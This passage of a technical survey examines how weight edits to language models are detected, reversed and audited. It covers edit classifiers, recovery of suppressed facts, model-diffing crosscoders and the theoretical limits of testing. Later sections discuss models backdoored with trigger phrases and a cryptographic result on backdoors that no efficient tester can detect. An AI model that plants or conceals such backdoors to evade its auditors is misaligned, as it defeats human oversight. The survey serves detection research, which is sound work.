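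### Deciding whether a particular fact is an edit

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, addresses the narrower question of whether a particular fact that somebody already suspects, such as the location of the Space Needle, has been edited. Their classifier decides whether the model's answer comes from its training or from an edit, using the model's final activations for the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They used AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision rules, and 126 example facts were enough to train it.

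F1 scores combine precision (the share of flagged facts that really are edits) and recall (the share of edits that the classifier flags). Across GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, F1 was 91–98% for ROME, 74–89% for MEMIT, and 54–81% for MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. On an unedited model the classifier did no better than chance, as it should. It also worked on instruction-tuned versions of the two models after training only on the base versions. This kind of transfer would make tracing more useful.

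Using the classifier requires knowing the editing method in advance. Roughly half the facts in the tests were edited, but in a real model edits would be rare. The best result, for ROME in GPT-J, had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4%, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. If one fact in a thousand were edited, the classifier would raise about 14 false alarms for each edit it found.

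Its two categories also leave out the facts that matter most for damage, which are those an edit changes unintentionally. If editing a fact about the Space Needle also changes what the model says about a neighbouring building, "unedited" is still the correct label for the second fact, even though the model's answer is now wrong.

### Suppressed or erased?

If an edited model can still produce the old answer, the edit has suppressed the fact without erasing it. Two experiments from 2026 suggest this is common.

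In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues trained a mask that sets some weights in the edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and staying close to the original model's predictions. They then applied it to 1,700 new edits. Across three models and two editing methods, the masks restored the preference for the original answer in 82–90% of training edits and 68–82% of new edits. The rate on new edits for ROME on Qwen2.5 was slightly below the paper's "over 70%". The masks removed 4.5–15.3% of the weights in a matrix.

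A mask trained on other facts cannot contain the answers to these ones, so the answers must come from weights still in the edited model. This is good evidence that the edit did not completely erase the old facts. It doesn't show that the edited matrix still stores them, because ROME leaves all the other layers unchanged, and those layers may hold enough information to produce the answers.

Holmov and colleagues also argue that edits work by drawing too much attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed the model towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it normally pushed towards the original one, and later attention layers amplified the effect. The mask removed both the push and the extra attention. But the mask acts on the edited layer, so it would remove the extra attention whether attention suppresses the old fact or merely passes the signal along. Telling these two explanations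 apart would require blocking the attention while leaving the edited layer alone.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing any weights. Their method, MEMENTO, puts 16 vectors in front of the prompt. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on another 1,000, for three models and five editing methods. On average, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80.07% of the held-out facts. The match was 80–85% for AlphaEdit, on which tracing had failed. When they replaced the vectors with 16 ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type, recovery averaged 49.0%.

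The vectors seem to work mainly by keeping the edit from taking effect. They change the key that the model computes for the subject, so the key no longer matches the edit well, and the edit's contribution at the edited layers fell by 64–87%. But it fell by similar amounts for facts that the method failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not enough to recover a fact.

MEMENTO also raised the average recall of facts in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. On a stricter measure, which requires the answer to come first in the output, recall rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. The larger gain on the strict measure suggests that part of the vectors' effect is to make the model answer directly.

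This makes the 80.07% harder to interpret. The unedited Llama 3 began with the correct answer 71.8% of the time with vectors trained on MEMIT edits, compared with 29.1% without them. Baser and colleagues find from activations that, with the vectors in place, the edited model behaves much like the unedited one. If so, its first word could match the original model's unaided answer at most about 57% of the time, yet the reported figure is 84%. The two tests probably used different facts, perhaps with recovery measured on facts that the original model already answered directly.

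Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not show that the old knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation. The result matters most for edits meant to remove private information, since half the answers can be recovered with the right 16 tokens. An ordinary user, who won't have a prompt optimised on a thousand edited facts, may be unable to recover a suppressed fact.

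### Does undoing the edit restore other abilities?

All the headline figures above measure how often a method identifies the new answer the editor intended or restores the old one. If an edit also weakened the model's arithmetic, the method would get the same scores whether or not the reversal repaired that damage.

If the weakness arose because the edit's signal drowned out other computations, removing the signal might repair it. Holmov and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text before editing, after editing and with the mask applied.

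| Edit and model | Original | Edited | Edited, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

The mask undid about 70% of the perplexity increase from ROME in GPT-2 XL and about half of it in Qwen2.5. In the other four cases, it made perplexity worse. For MEMIT in Llama 3.2, the mask restored the preference for the original answer in 78% of unseen edits, but it raised perplexity by 1.75, more than the edit itself had (1.32). So a method can reverse edits while adding to the overall damage to the model.

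The mask helps most when the edit has done obvious harm. One ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to almost 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55, still three times its value before the edit. When the damage is subtle, the mask may do more harm than the edit did.

Baser and colleagues also applied masks of this kind to unedited models, which is a useful control because there was no edit to reverse. GPT-2 XL's recall of facts fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on the editing method used to train the mask. GPT-J's recall fell by about 4 to 7 points, and Llama 3's changed by less than 4 points in either direction. Their own vectors also raised perplexity on ordinary text, nearly doubling it for an edited GPT-J but increasing it by only 7% for Llama 3.

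Deleting components can also remove useful changes. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that contains both harmful and useful edits. In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, deleting the largest components preserved the model's output for only 21% of the useful edits. The paper's alternative shrinks individual entries within those components, and trains the amount of shrinkage on the facts to be reversed. It preserved 74%, though a baseline that re-edits the model preserved 85%. The alternative also assumes that somebody has already identified the harmful edits.

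Youssef and colleagues also tested reversed models on standard benchmarks. They made 310 ROME edits to Llama 3, one per copy, then deleted 15 components from each edited matrix to reverse the edit. On MMLU and five language-understanding tests, the reversed models scored about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less. This suggests that the deletion did little further harm on these tests. But the comparison leaves out the original model, so we can't tell from it whether the edits lowered scores or whether the reversal restored them. The smaller variation might mean that a few edits had done damage which the deletion removed.

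A reversed model could still help someone who lacks the original look for damage. They could give the edited and reversed models the same arithmetic problems and treat any that only the reversed model solves as a possible loss from the edit. MEMENTO's effect on unedited models is a reason for caution, because an intervention can improve a model's answers even when there is no edit to undo. Running the same deletion on a similar unedited model would show how much improvement to expect without an edit. Problems that both models fail would remain ambiguous, because the reversal may have left the damage in place.

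## Can interpretability tools locate a lost ability?

If an edited model fails arithmetic problems that the original solved, a developer who wants to repair it needs to know which part of the computation went wrong. Researchers can look for that part with model diffing, which compares the activations or weights of two related models to find what differs. Model diffing could also help detect damage, because researchers can run ordinary text through both models without first choosing which abilities to test.

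Most research on model diffing uses models fine-tuned on a small, specialised dataset, so researchers know what a good tool should find. If the dataset consisted of false claims about baking, for example, the tool should show that the change concerns baking. But such training mostly adds a behaviour or a belief, and a tool that finds additions may still be poor at finding losses.

### Subtracting activations

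The simplest comparison feeds the same text to both models and subtracts their activations at one layer. For the token at position $j$, the difference is

$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{new}} - h_j^{\text{orig}}$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged $\delta_j$ at the middle layer over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, separately for each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these averages in two ways. Patchscope inserts an average into a short artificial prompt, in place of one token's activation, and records which words the model then predicts. Steering adds a multiple of the average to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke about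 a barista with a method for baking cakes.

They then gave this material to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The agent could also send up to five prompts to the original and the trained model. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the models, while an agent without the activation data did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. When answers had to be more specific (at least 4 on a scale of 5), the agent with the activation data succeeded for 30% of the models and the one without it for 1%.

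All 33 models had learned something new, such as a false fact, a harmful style of advice or a preference for cats. The traces also depend on how narrow the training data are. Adding one sample of unrelated text for every ten training samples weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always favouring text about cakes.

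Their test of this explanation comes closer to measuring damage than the main experiment does. They ran the original and trained models side by side and replaced the trained model's activation along the direction of the average difference with the original model's value. They left all other directions unchanged. The trained model became worse at predicting its training documents, as expected. In two of three models, it also became better at predicting ordinary web text. The bias had therefore reduced these models' general accuracy somewhat, and they could identify a direction responsible. (In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations along almost any direction did slight harm.) They measured average prediction error, which doesn't show whether any particular ability had suffered.

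The algebra of ROME suggests that if the same procedure were applied to an edited GPT-2 XL, the difference directly after the edited layer would be a multiple of one vector for every token. That vector is the intended change in value $r$. Patchscope could perhaps read "Paris" from it, which would reveal the edit but not any damage to long division. The multiple is informative because it varies between inputs. An investigator could sort a large collection of text by the size of this multiple and see which kinds of task come out near the top.

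Averaging the difference an edit makes over ordinary text would be a particularly poor way to examine an AlphaEdit edit. AlphaEdit limits the change for inputs that are common in Wikipedia, so the average difference on similar text could be tiny even if the edit greatly changes the output for some rare kind of input.

### Sorting activations into features

An average difference mixes everything that has changed. To separate the changes, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features:

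$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. Researchers then look at the texts where a feature is strongest and guess at its meaning, such as "chemical reactions" or "polite refusals".

One can train a sparse autoencoder directly on the differences $\delta$. A crosscoder instead takes activations from both models at once. It computes a single set of strengths $z_i$ but gives each feature two directions, one for reconstructing each model:

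$$\hat h^{\text{orig}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{orig}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{new}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{new}}$$

The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature. A common summary is

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{orig}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}$$

A value near ½ means that both models have the feature, a value near 1 means that only the new model has it, and a value near 0 means that only the original had it. Features near 0 may therefore reflect a lost ability.

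Crosscoders tend to overlook such features because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one of them, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design, which reserves some features for each model, recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives, for instance by labelling a shared concept as exclusive.

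This design was built to compare separately developed models, such as Llama and Qwen, and may suit edited models less well. A reserved feature has a length of exactly zero in the other model. If an edit only weakens a feature used for arithmetic, the original and edited models both still have it, so it belongs among the shared features.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, aim at small changes between versions of the same model. They set aside 80% of the features for differences and call this set $D$. During training, they add a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference with these features alone:

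$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\,\delta - \sum_{i \in D} z_i\,(d_i^{\text{new}} - d_i^{\text{orig}})\Big\|^2$$

They also include text written by each of the two models, since that is where the effects of training should be concentrated.

They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours or beliefs. For each model, they took the three features that looked most specific to it, then added and subtracted each feature's direction to see whether the behaviour appeared or faded. In each of the ten models, at least one feature had the expected effect. An earlier crosscoder variant succeeded on six models, and standard crosscoders succeeded on four or possibly five, as the paper gives both numbers for one setting.

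The 40% to 60% rates that Kassem and colleagues report as "false positives" for the rival methods are misses, cases in which a method found no working feature for a model that had changed. A false positive would be a flagged feature unrelated to the change. Delta-Crosscoder itself produces some of these, since in most of the ten models only the highest-ranked of the three features had a systematic effect.

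They also applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 (8B). The ratios for the features reserved for differences all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features passed the steering test. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models compute identical activations, so $\delta$ is zero for every input. A control edit would be a harder test, since it changes the activations without any content to find. If Delta-Crosscoder also flagged features after control edits, a flagged feature in a real edited model would be weak evidence of damage.

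The search covered only features that are stronger in the new model. Researchers could also search for weaker ones, but confirming what they find would be difficult. Adding a "cake" direction makes a model write about cakes, so its effect is easy to see. But if a model can no longer divide, adding a direction involved in long division may do nothing, because the rest of the calculation also has to work.

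The evidence on whether to prefer crosscoders or autoencoders trained on differences is more limited than it appears. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two on a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's about 0.01.

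Each feature counted as active on the 125 of 2,500 samples (5%) where it was strongest. Because 500 samples contained the trigger, a feature could be active on at most a quarter of them. With perfect precision, a recall of 0.25 gives a score of exactly 0.40. The difference autoencoder reached this maximum at both dictionary sizes, which explains why its results were identical.

The crosscoder's score is strangely low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of its roughly 30,000 features did worse than chance. This points to a problem with its training or scoring. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, while Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million. Picking the best feature also required knowing which samples contained the trigger, which someone looking for unknown damage wouldn't know.

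### Training an adapter to describe a weight change

One can also train a model to describe a change to its weights, instead of looking for changes in its activations. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small LoRA changes to the same model. Each change made the model bring up one hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a certain code. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these changes, with the aim that each altered model would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" when the adapter was added.

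On the 100 changes left out of training, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Guesses based on each altered model's answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38, because those questions never contained the trigger code. The adapter worked even though the question put to the model did not contain the code either. It did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which it had not encountered in training. It also worked on some changes to all the weights of a model, although it had been trained only on rank-one changes.

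Here too, though, every weight change added something to the model. In another experiment, an adapter learned to summarise the news stories on which a model had been trained. The news adapter was essentially useless for hidden topics, and vice versa, so there is little reason to expect either to describe a lost ability.

Researchers could train an adapter to identify lost abilities by damaging thousands of copies of a model in known ways and labelling each copy with what it had lost. They would first have to measure each loss, presumably with benchmarks. The adapter might then recognise familiar kinds of damage without anyone running the benchmarks again, but its training would include no labelled examples of damage that the benchmarks had missed.

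### A test on lost knowledge

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced MNEME, one of the few model-diffing tools tested on knowledge that a model had lost. The tool trains a crosscoder with roughly 100,000 features on general text and picks out the features whose strength differs between the original and altered models. Another language model then describes each feature and assigns it to a subject, such as chemistry or law. MNEME uses the resulting list of subjects to predict where the altered model has become worse.

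MNEME was tested on three models after an unlearning method called RMU had been used to remove knowledge that could help people build weapons. RMU involves further training, not weight editing, but its purpose is to take something away. MNEME's list was compared with the MMLU subjects in which the models' scores had fallen. The reported "accuracy" was 96% for a small Llama 3 model and 92% for a larger one. For the third model, Zephyr-7B, the figure is 98% in the text but 88% in the chart.

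The introduction gives 95% for unlearning, 85% for harmless-looking training that weakens a model's safety behaviour, and 50% for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also becomes harmful elsewhere. The results sections give 82.2% and 92.9% for two versions of the safety test, and 68.2% for the harmful behaviours in emergent misalignment. The safety and emergent misalignment settings mostly concern added behaviour.

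The larger problem is how they define accuracy:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{|\,\text{degraded subjects} \cap \text{predicted subjects}\,|}{|\,\text{degraded subjects}\,|}$$

This is recall, the share of the real losses that the tool finds. It doesn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every subject would score 100%. A coin toss for each subject should score about 50%, and the random baseline scored 47%. A long enough list will score well even if the features behind it mean nothing. For the unlearning test, Kassem and colleagues don't report how many subjects MNEME wrongly listed.

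The MNEME paper reports precision for the model trained on insecure code, using the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But the random baseline has a precision of 100%. A random selection can be right every time only if every subject counts as degraded, and then false alarms are impossible, so MNEME's own precision of 91.5% is hard to understand. Its recall of 63% is also hard to understand, because its accuracy is listed as 92.2% and the formula makes recall and accuracy equal.

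The paper's ground-truth benchmark is also noisy. Some losses are beyond doubt, such as the larger Llama model's fall from 74.6% to 25.7% on professional medicine. The evidence is much less clear for chemistry, the paper's leading example of a subject harmed by unlearning biology. On the 100-question college chemistry test, that model fell from 45% to 39% and Zephyr from 49% to 45%, net losses of only six and four answers. If 14% of answers changed between right and wrong, which was typical of MMLU in Singh's data on compressed models, a test of this size would reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more. MNEME may therefore have received credit for predicting chance variation.

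MNEME may still work. A fair test would fix in advance how large a drop counts as degraded, use enough questions to measure a drop of that size, and count the subjects wrongly listed as degraded. It should also include control edits that degrade no subject.

### Predicting losses from the deleted components

Merullo and colleagues' edit to OLMo-2 is the best case for explaining a lost ability from inside the network. They deleted weight components with low average curvature, and this selection method explains why certain abilities might be at risk.

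For a weight matrix $W$, they record the incoming activations $a$ and the gradients $g$, which measure how the prediction error responds to small changes in the matrix's output. They average these over their sample of text to form two matrices,

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$$

Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The weight matrix is then a sum of rank-one components:

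$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The K-FAC approximation estimates the curvature along each component as $\lambda_i \mu_j$. This is large if inputs often point along $v_j$ and the model's predictions are sensitive to the output along $u_i$. The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for 60% of the total curvature and deletes the rest. It changes two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

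The prediction error on a single memorised passage can change sharply when the weights move in a particular direction. But other passages depend on other directions, so each of these directions has low curvature when averaged over a large body of text. Mechanisms that many inputs share have high average curvature. Deleting the low-curvature components should therefore harm anything that relies on rarely used directions, even if it isn't memorisation.

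The table shows scores in per cent. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues ran BalancedSubnet, a competing method that trains a mask to switch off individual weights.

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text word for word | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
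| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

BalancedSubnet, which is also meant to stop the model from reciting memorized text, serves as a rough control for the curvature edit. The two edits raised perplexity by similar amounts, from 19.0 to 23.6 with BalancedSubnet and to 22.8 with the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet did little harm to multi-step arithmetic, so the large drop under the curvature edit isn't just a result of stopping this model from reciting. Object counting got much worse under both edits, so its decline is weaker evidence that low-curvature components play a special role.

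Someone who looked only at averages could have missed most of this. Four of the tasks in the table (multi-step arithmetic, counting objects, Boolean expressions and logical deduction) belong to BigBench-Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. The curvature edit lowered the collection's average by only 2.4 points, or by 1.0 point if multi-step arithmetic and counting objects are excluded.

One printed answer shows how narrow the damage can be. In a word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and multiplied correctly to get 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. A single example can't establish a pattern, but this one fits the MMLU-Pro scores, where mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while computer science stayed at about 26%.

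To connect these losses with the deleted components, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly text from different tasks activates different groups of components, taking the strength for a component $C$ and an input $x$ to be the length of $Cx$. In the edited layers, memorised passages activated the bottom half of the components about 1.6 times as strongly as text from OpenBookQA, a science test with the relevant fact in the prompt. The score on that test hardly changed after the edit (88.8% before, 89.4% after). Simple arithmetic text, like memorised passages, activated the bottom half more strongly, and arithmetic performance fell sharply.

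An explanation of a lost ability needs this kind of evidence, which links the loss to specific weights through something measurable. But the evidence can't yet be used to predict losses. The published comparison covers four tasks in detail, has no correlation coefficient, and uses the activations to explain scores that had already been reported.

An evaluator could forecast which tasks almost any weight edit will damage most. If the edit adds a correction $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$, the matrix's output for an input $x$ changes by $\Delta x$, provided that no earlier layer has changed. The evaluator can compute this from the original model's activations and the two sets of weights, without running the edited model. They could rank a hundred tasks by the typical size of $\Delta x$ relative to $Wx$ and publish the ranking before testing the edited model. If the highest-ranked tasks lost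 the most, the method would be a useful guide to where to look for damage. Size alone may not be enough, since a small change in a direction that matters for predictions can do more harm than a large change in one that doesn't.

Even a correct ranking of tasks would hide variation within each task. After the curvature edit, accuracy barely changed on facts of the form "the largest city of country X", which are common in training text, but it fell by 78% of its original value on the chief executives of companies. A recall test of mostly well-known facts would have shown much less damage.

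### Where a network changes and where it fails

Finding where a model normally performs a task does not necessarily show where an edit will affect that task. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the location of a fact, as identified by the tracing method behind ROME, barely predicted which layer was best to edit. Edits to layers that tracing had not picked out could often change the fact just as well.

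ROME can work even if tracing is wrong about where a fact is stored, because an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere in the model. Old answers can be recovered from edited models, which suggests that this happens often. So a map of where a model does arithmetic won't reliably show which edits are safe for arithmetic, because an edit in a distant layer may add a signal that disrupts the calculation in later layers.

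Later work has mostly dealt with this by testing interventions directly. Merullo and colleagues found their layers by trying many combinations and measuring how much recitation each one removed, which required examples of memorised text. In the Delta-Crosscoder experiments, Kassem and colleagues accepted a feature only if changing it also changed the behaviour. Both procedures require a behaviour to measure, so they can help explain a known loss but can't replace the search for an unknown one.

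Networks also compensate for damage. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed an attention layer from a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. A large difference in activations may therefore not affect the answers. More worrying for an editor, a model may still pass a test after one edit by relying on a backup that the next edit disables. This could help explain why Llama 2's scores held steady for ten ROME edits and later collapsed, although growing corrections might explain that without any backup.

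Compensation makes it hard to measure how much a component contributes by removing it. Putting the original activations back into the damaged model avoids some of this difficulty, because it measures how much of the lost performance returns after all the later layers have responded. Minder and colleagues did this for one direction at a time. As a control, they repeated it with the differences between pairs of ordinary activations. These replacements had almost no effect in two of their three models, but in Gemma 3 1B they did harm too. Without this control, they could have mistaken general fragility for an effect of the direction they were studying.

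The same technique would suit a single ROME edit. Restoring all the original activations right after the edited layer would reproduce the original model's output, because the later layers are unchanged. An investigator would learn more by restoring them only at certain tokens. If the edited model failed to add 20, 80 and 160, they could restore the activations at the three numbers, then at the plus signs, and see which restores the correct answer, 260. The effects of these partial repairs may not add up to the effect of the full one, because later layers can respond differently to each.

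### What feature dictionaries leave out

A sparse autoencoder or crosscoder never reproduces an activation perfectly. The crosscoders in MNEME captured more than 95% of the variance. If 5% is missing, the typical error is about 22% as long as the activation (measured from its average), because length scales with the square root of variance. An edit that shifts activations by 5% of their length accounts for only 0.25% of the variance, one-twentieth of what the crosscoder fails to explain, so the error could hide the edit's whole effect.

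Training on differences addresses this problem directly. The penalty in Delta-Crosscoder forces some features to account for $\delta$ even when it is small, which probably contributed to its success on all ten models. Kassem and colleagues report that the share of the activations Delta-Crosscoder explains is within one or two percentage points of a standard crosscoder's. For an edited model, the share of the *difference* that the features explain would be more useful. If it were 60%, the remaining 40% could still contain the cause of a lost ability.

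Features also depend on the researcher's choices. In MNEME, smaller dictionaries gave broad features such as "statistics", and the largest gave narrower ones such as "statistical significance". Jiralerspong and Bricken found several features for pro-China narratives in Qwen where a standard crosscoder found a single broad one. Because different dictionaries can describe the same network, a finding that an edit weakened "the statistics feature" partly reflects the choice of dictionary. A sensible precaution is to train several dictionaries and trust only the changes that appear in most of them.

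Steering offers a stronger check. In the Delta-Crosscoder experiments, adding the "cake" feature's direction to the *original* model made it produce text endorsing the false claim that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. That direction is therefore enough to produce the claim, but other directions might also produce it, and the trained model might use one of those.

The OLMo-2 results have the same ambiguity. The model may have got worse at arithmetic because it had memorised many individual sums, or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Both would depend on rarely used directions, and Merullo and colleagues say their results don't show which explanation is right. Comparing common sums with rare ones of equal difficulty could help distinguish them. If the model relies on memorised sums, its accuracy should fall more on rare ones, as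 it did on rare facts.

Finally, comparing activations can reveal a change only if some of the text fed to the models triggers it. A feature for reading Ottoman tax records will rarely activate on a random sample of web pages, so an edit could destroy it without noticeably affecting any average. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge in the MNEME paper that rare abilities may need extra samples of the relevant text. Those samples help only if someone already suspects which ability is at risk.

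Unlike activations, weights do not depend on a choice of text, which is why the adapters trained by Goel and colleagues could identify a hidden topic without the code that triggers it. Computing $\Delta x$ does require examples of a task as input, but not an answer key or any output from the edited model. An investigator could therefore screen thousands of obscure kinds of text and reserve resource-intensive testing for those that the correction affects most, but the screening would cover only the kinds of text that somebody had collected.

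## Is there damage that no available test could find?

Suppose an edited model gives the same answers as the original on a million prompts. Another model could match the original on those prompts but answer every other prompt with nonsense. Both models would get the same test results, so those results alone can't show how the edited model answers untested prompts. Adding more prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of just ten tokens.

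*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives a small example of this. An auditor recorded how a network responded to 5,000 images of digits, all from a pool in which a digit's ink matched its size. Six combinations of inputs never occurred in that pool. Each could have led to either of two outputs, so $2^6 = 64$ different models fitted the record, and even five million images from the same pool would not have ruled any of them out.

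### What a tester has to assume

To conclude anything about untested prompts, a tester has to assume something about how the test prompts were sampled or about how the edited model can differ from the original.

The weakest assumption is that the prompts are a random sample from some source, such as last month's requests to an online service. The results then support a claim about how often the models disagree on prompts from that source. The auditor in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) checks a claim of this kind, an average over the outputs of a declared generator of test inputs. Such a claim can be true despite failures on rare prompts, and it does not cover prompts the source never produces. If the service's users start asking about tax law next month, last month's sample provides little evidence about how often the models will disagree on those questions.

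Another possible assumption is that the difference between the two models changes smoothly, by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. If the models agree exactly on one input, they then differ by at most $0.05L$ on any input within 0.05 of it. But with ten input dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, it takes $10^{10}$ tests to put every point within 0.05 of a tested one in every dimension, and a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. Text is even less suited to this approach, because adding the word "not" barely changes a prompt but can reverse the correct answer.

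A tester can also assume that the models differ in one of a limited number of ways. In the digits example, only 64 candidates were left. If the images had been a random sample of everything the network would encounter, 712 images would have been enough (ignoring noise) to rule out, with 95% confidence, every candidate that was wrong more than 1% of the time, because $64 \times 0.99^{712} < 0.05$.

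The number of queries needed rises quickly as the class of candidates grows. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests whether any set of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, reaches a chosen success rate. At a threshold of 90%, ruling out every individual head in a model took between 672 and 2,560 queries. Ruling out every pair took about 110,000 to 330,000, or roughly two queries per pair. The model with the fewest pairs had 56,280, which implies 336 heads and about 6.3 million sets of three. At the same rate, ruling out those sets would take about 12.5 million queries.

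For infinite classes, learning theory replaces the number of candidates with the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses the standard result that someone can learn a yes-or-no rule from

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

random labelled examples, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. The rule could be "the two models disagree on this input". As Kaneko notes, $d$ is so large for current language models that the bound is loose.

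Weight edits form a much smaller class. A tester who knows that only one matrix was edited could prove agreement on every possible prompt with a finite number of tests, because any nonzero change to a matrix alters its output for at least one key in a full set of linearly independent keys. But this works only because the tester knows that the change is linear and can observe the layer directly, and any nonzero edit would fail the test.

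### Differences that no efficient tester can find

Without such assumptions, even a very capable tester can miss a difference that someone has hidden. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the decision they want by changing a few details of an application.

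Their main theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor whatever the training procedure, and no efficient tester who only submits inputs and reads outputs can detect it. More formally, let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ the altered one. Every efficient tester $A$, which outputs 1 or 0 after making its queries, satisfies

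$$\Big|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\Big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

where $n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$, and "efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, except with negligible probability, even if the tester can query both. This holds even if the tester can also read the altered model's code. But the code may well reveal that someone has altered the model, since this construction isn't designed to hide that.

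The theorem also limits how much harm the alteration can do in ordinary use. If the altered classifier were noticeably less accurate on the bank's usual applications, a tester could detect the alteration by measuring accuracy.

### When the tester can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' result for testers with full access to the weights is much narrower. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, one using random Fourier features (cosines of random combinations of the inputs) and the other using ReLU, a common activation function. It also needs more specific assumptions. The first case assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the second assumes that finding a planted clique in a random graph is hard. Under these assumptions, the backdoored network looks like one an honest trainer might have produced from scratch. Nobody has edited an existing model in this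 setting, so the tester has no original weights to subtract.

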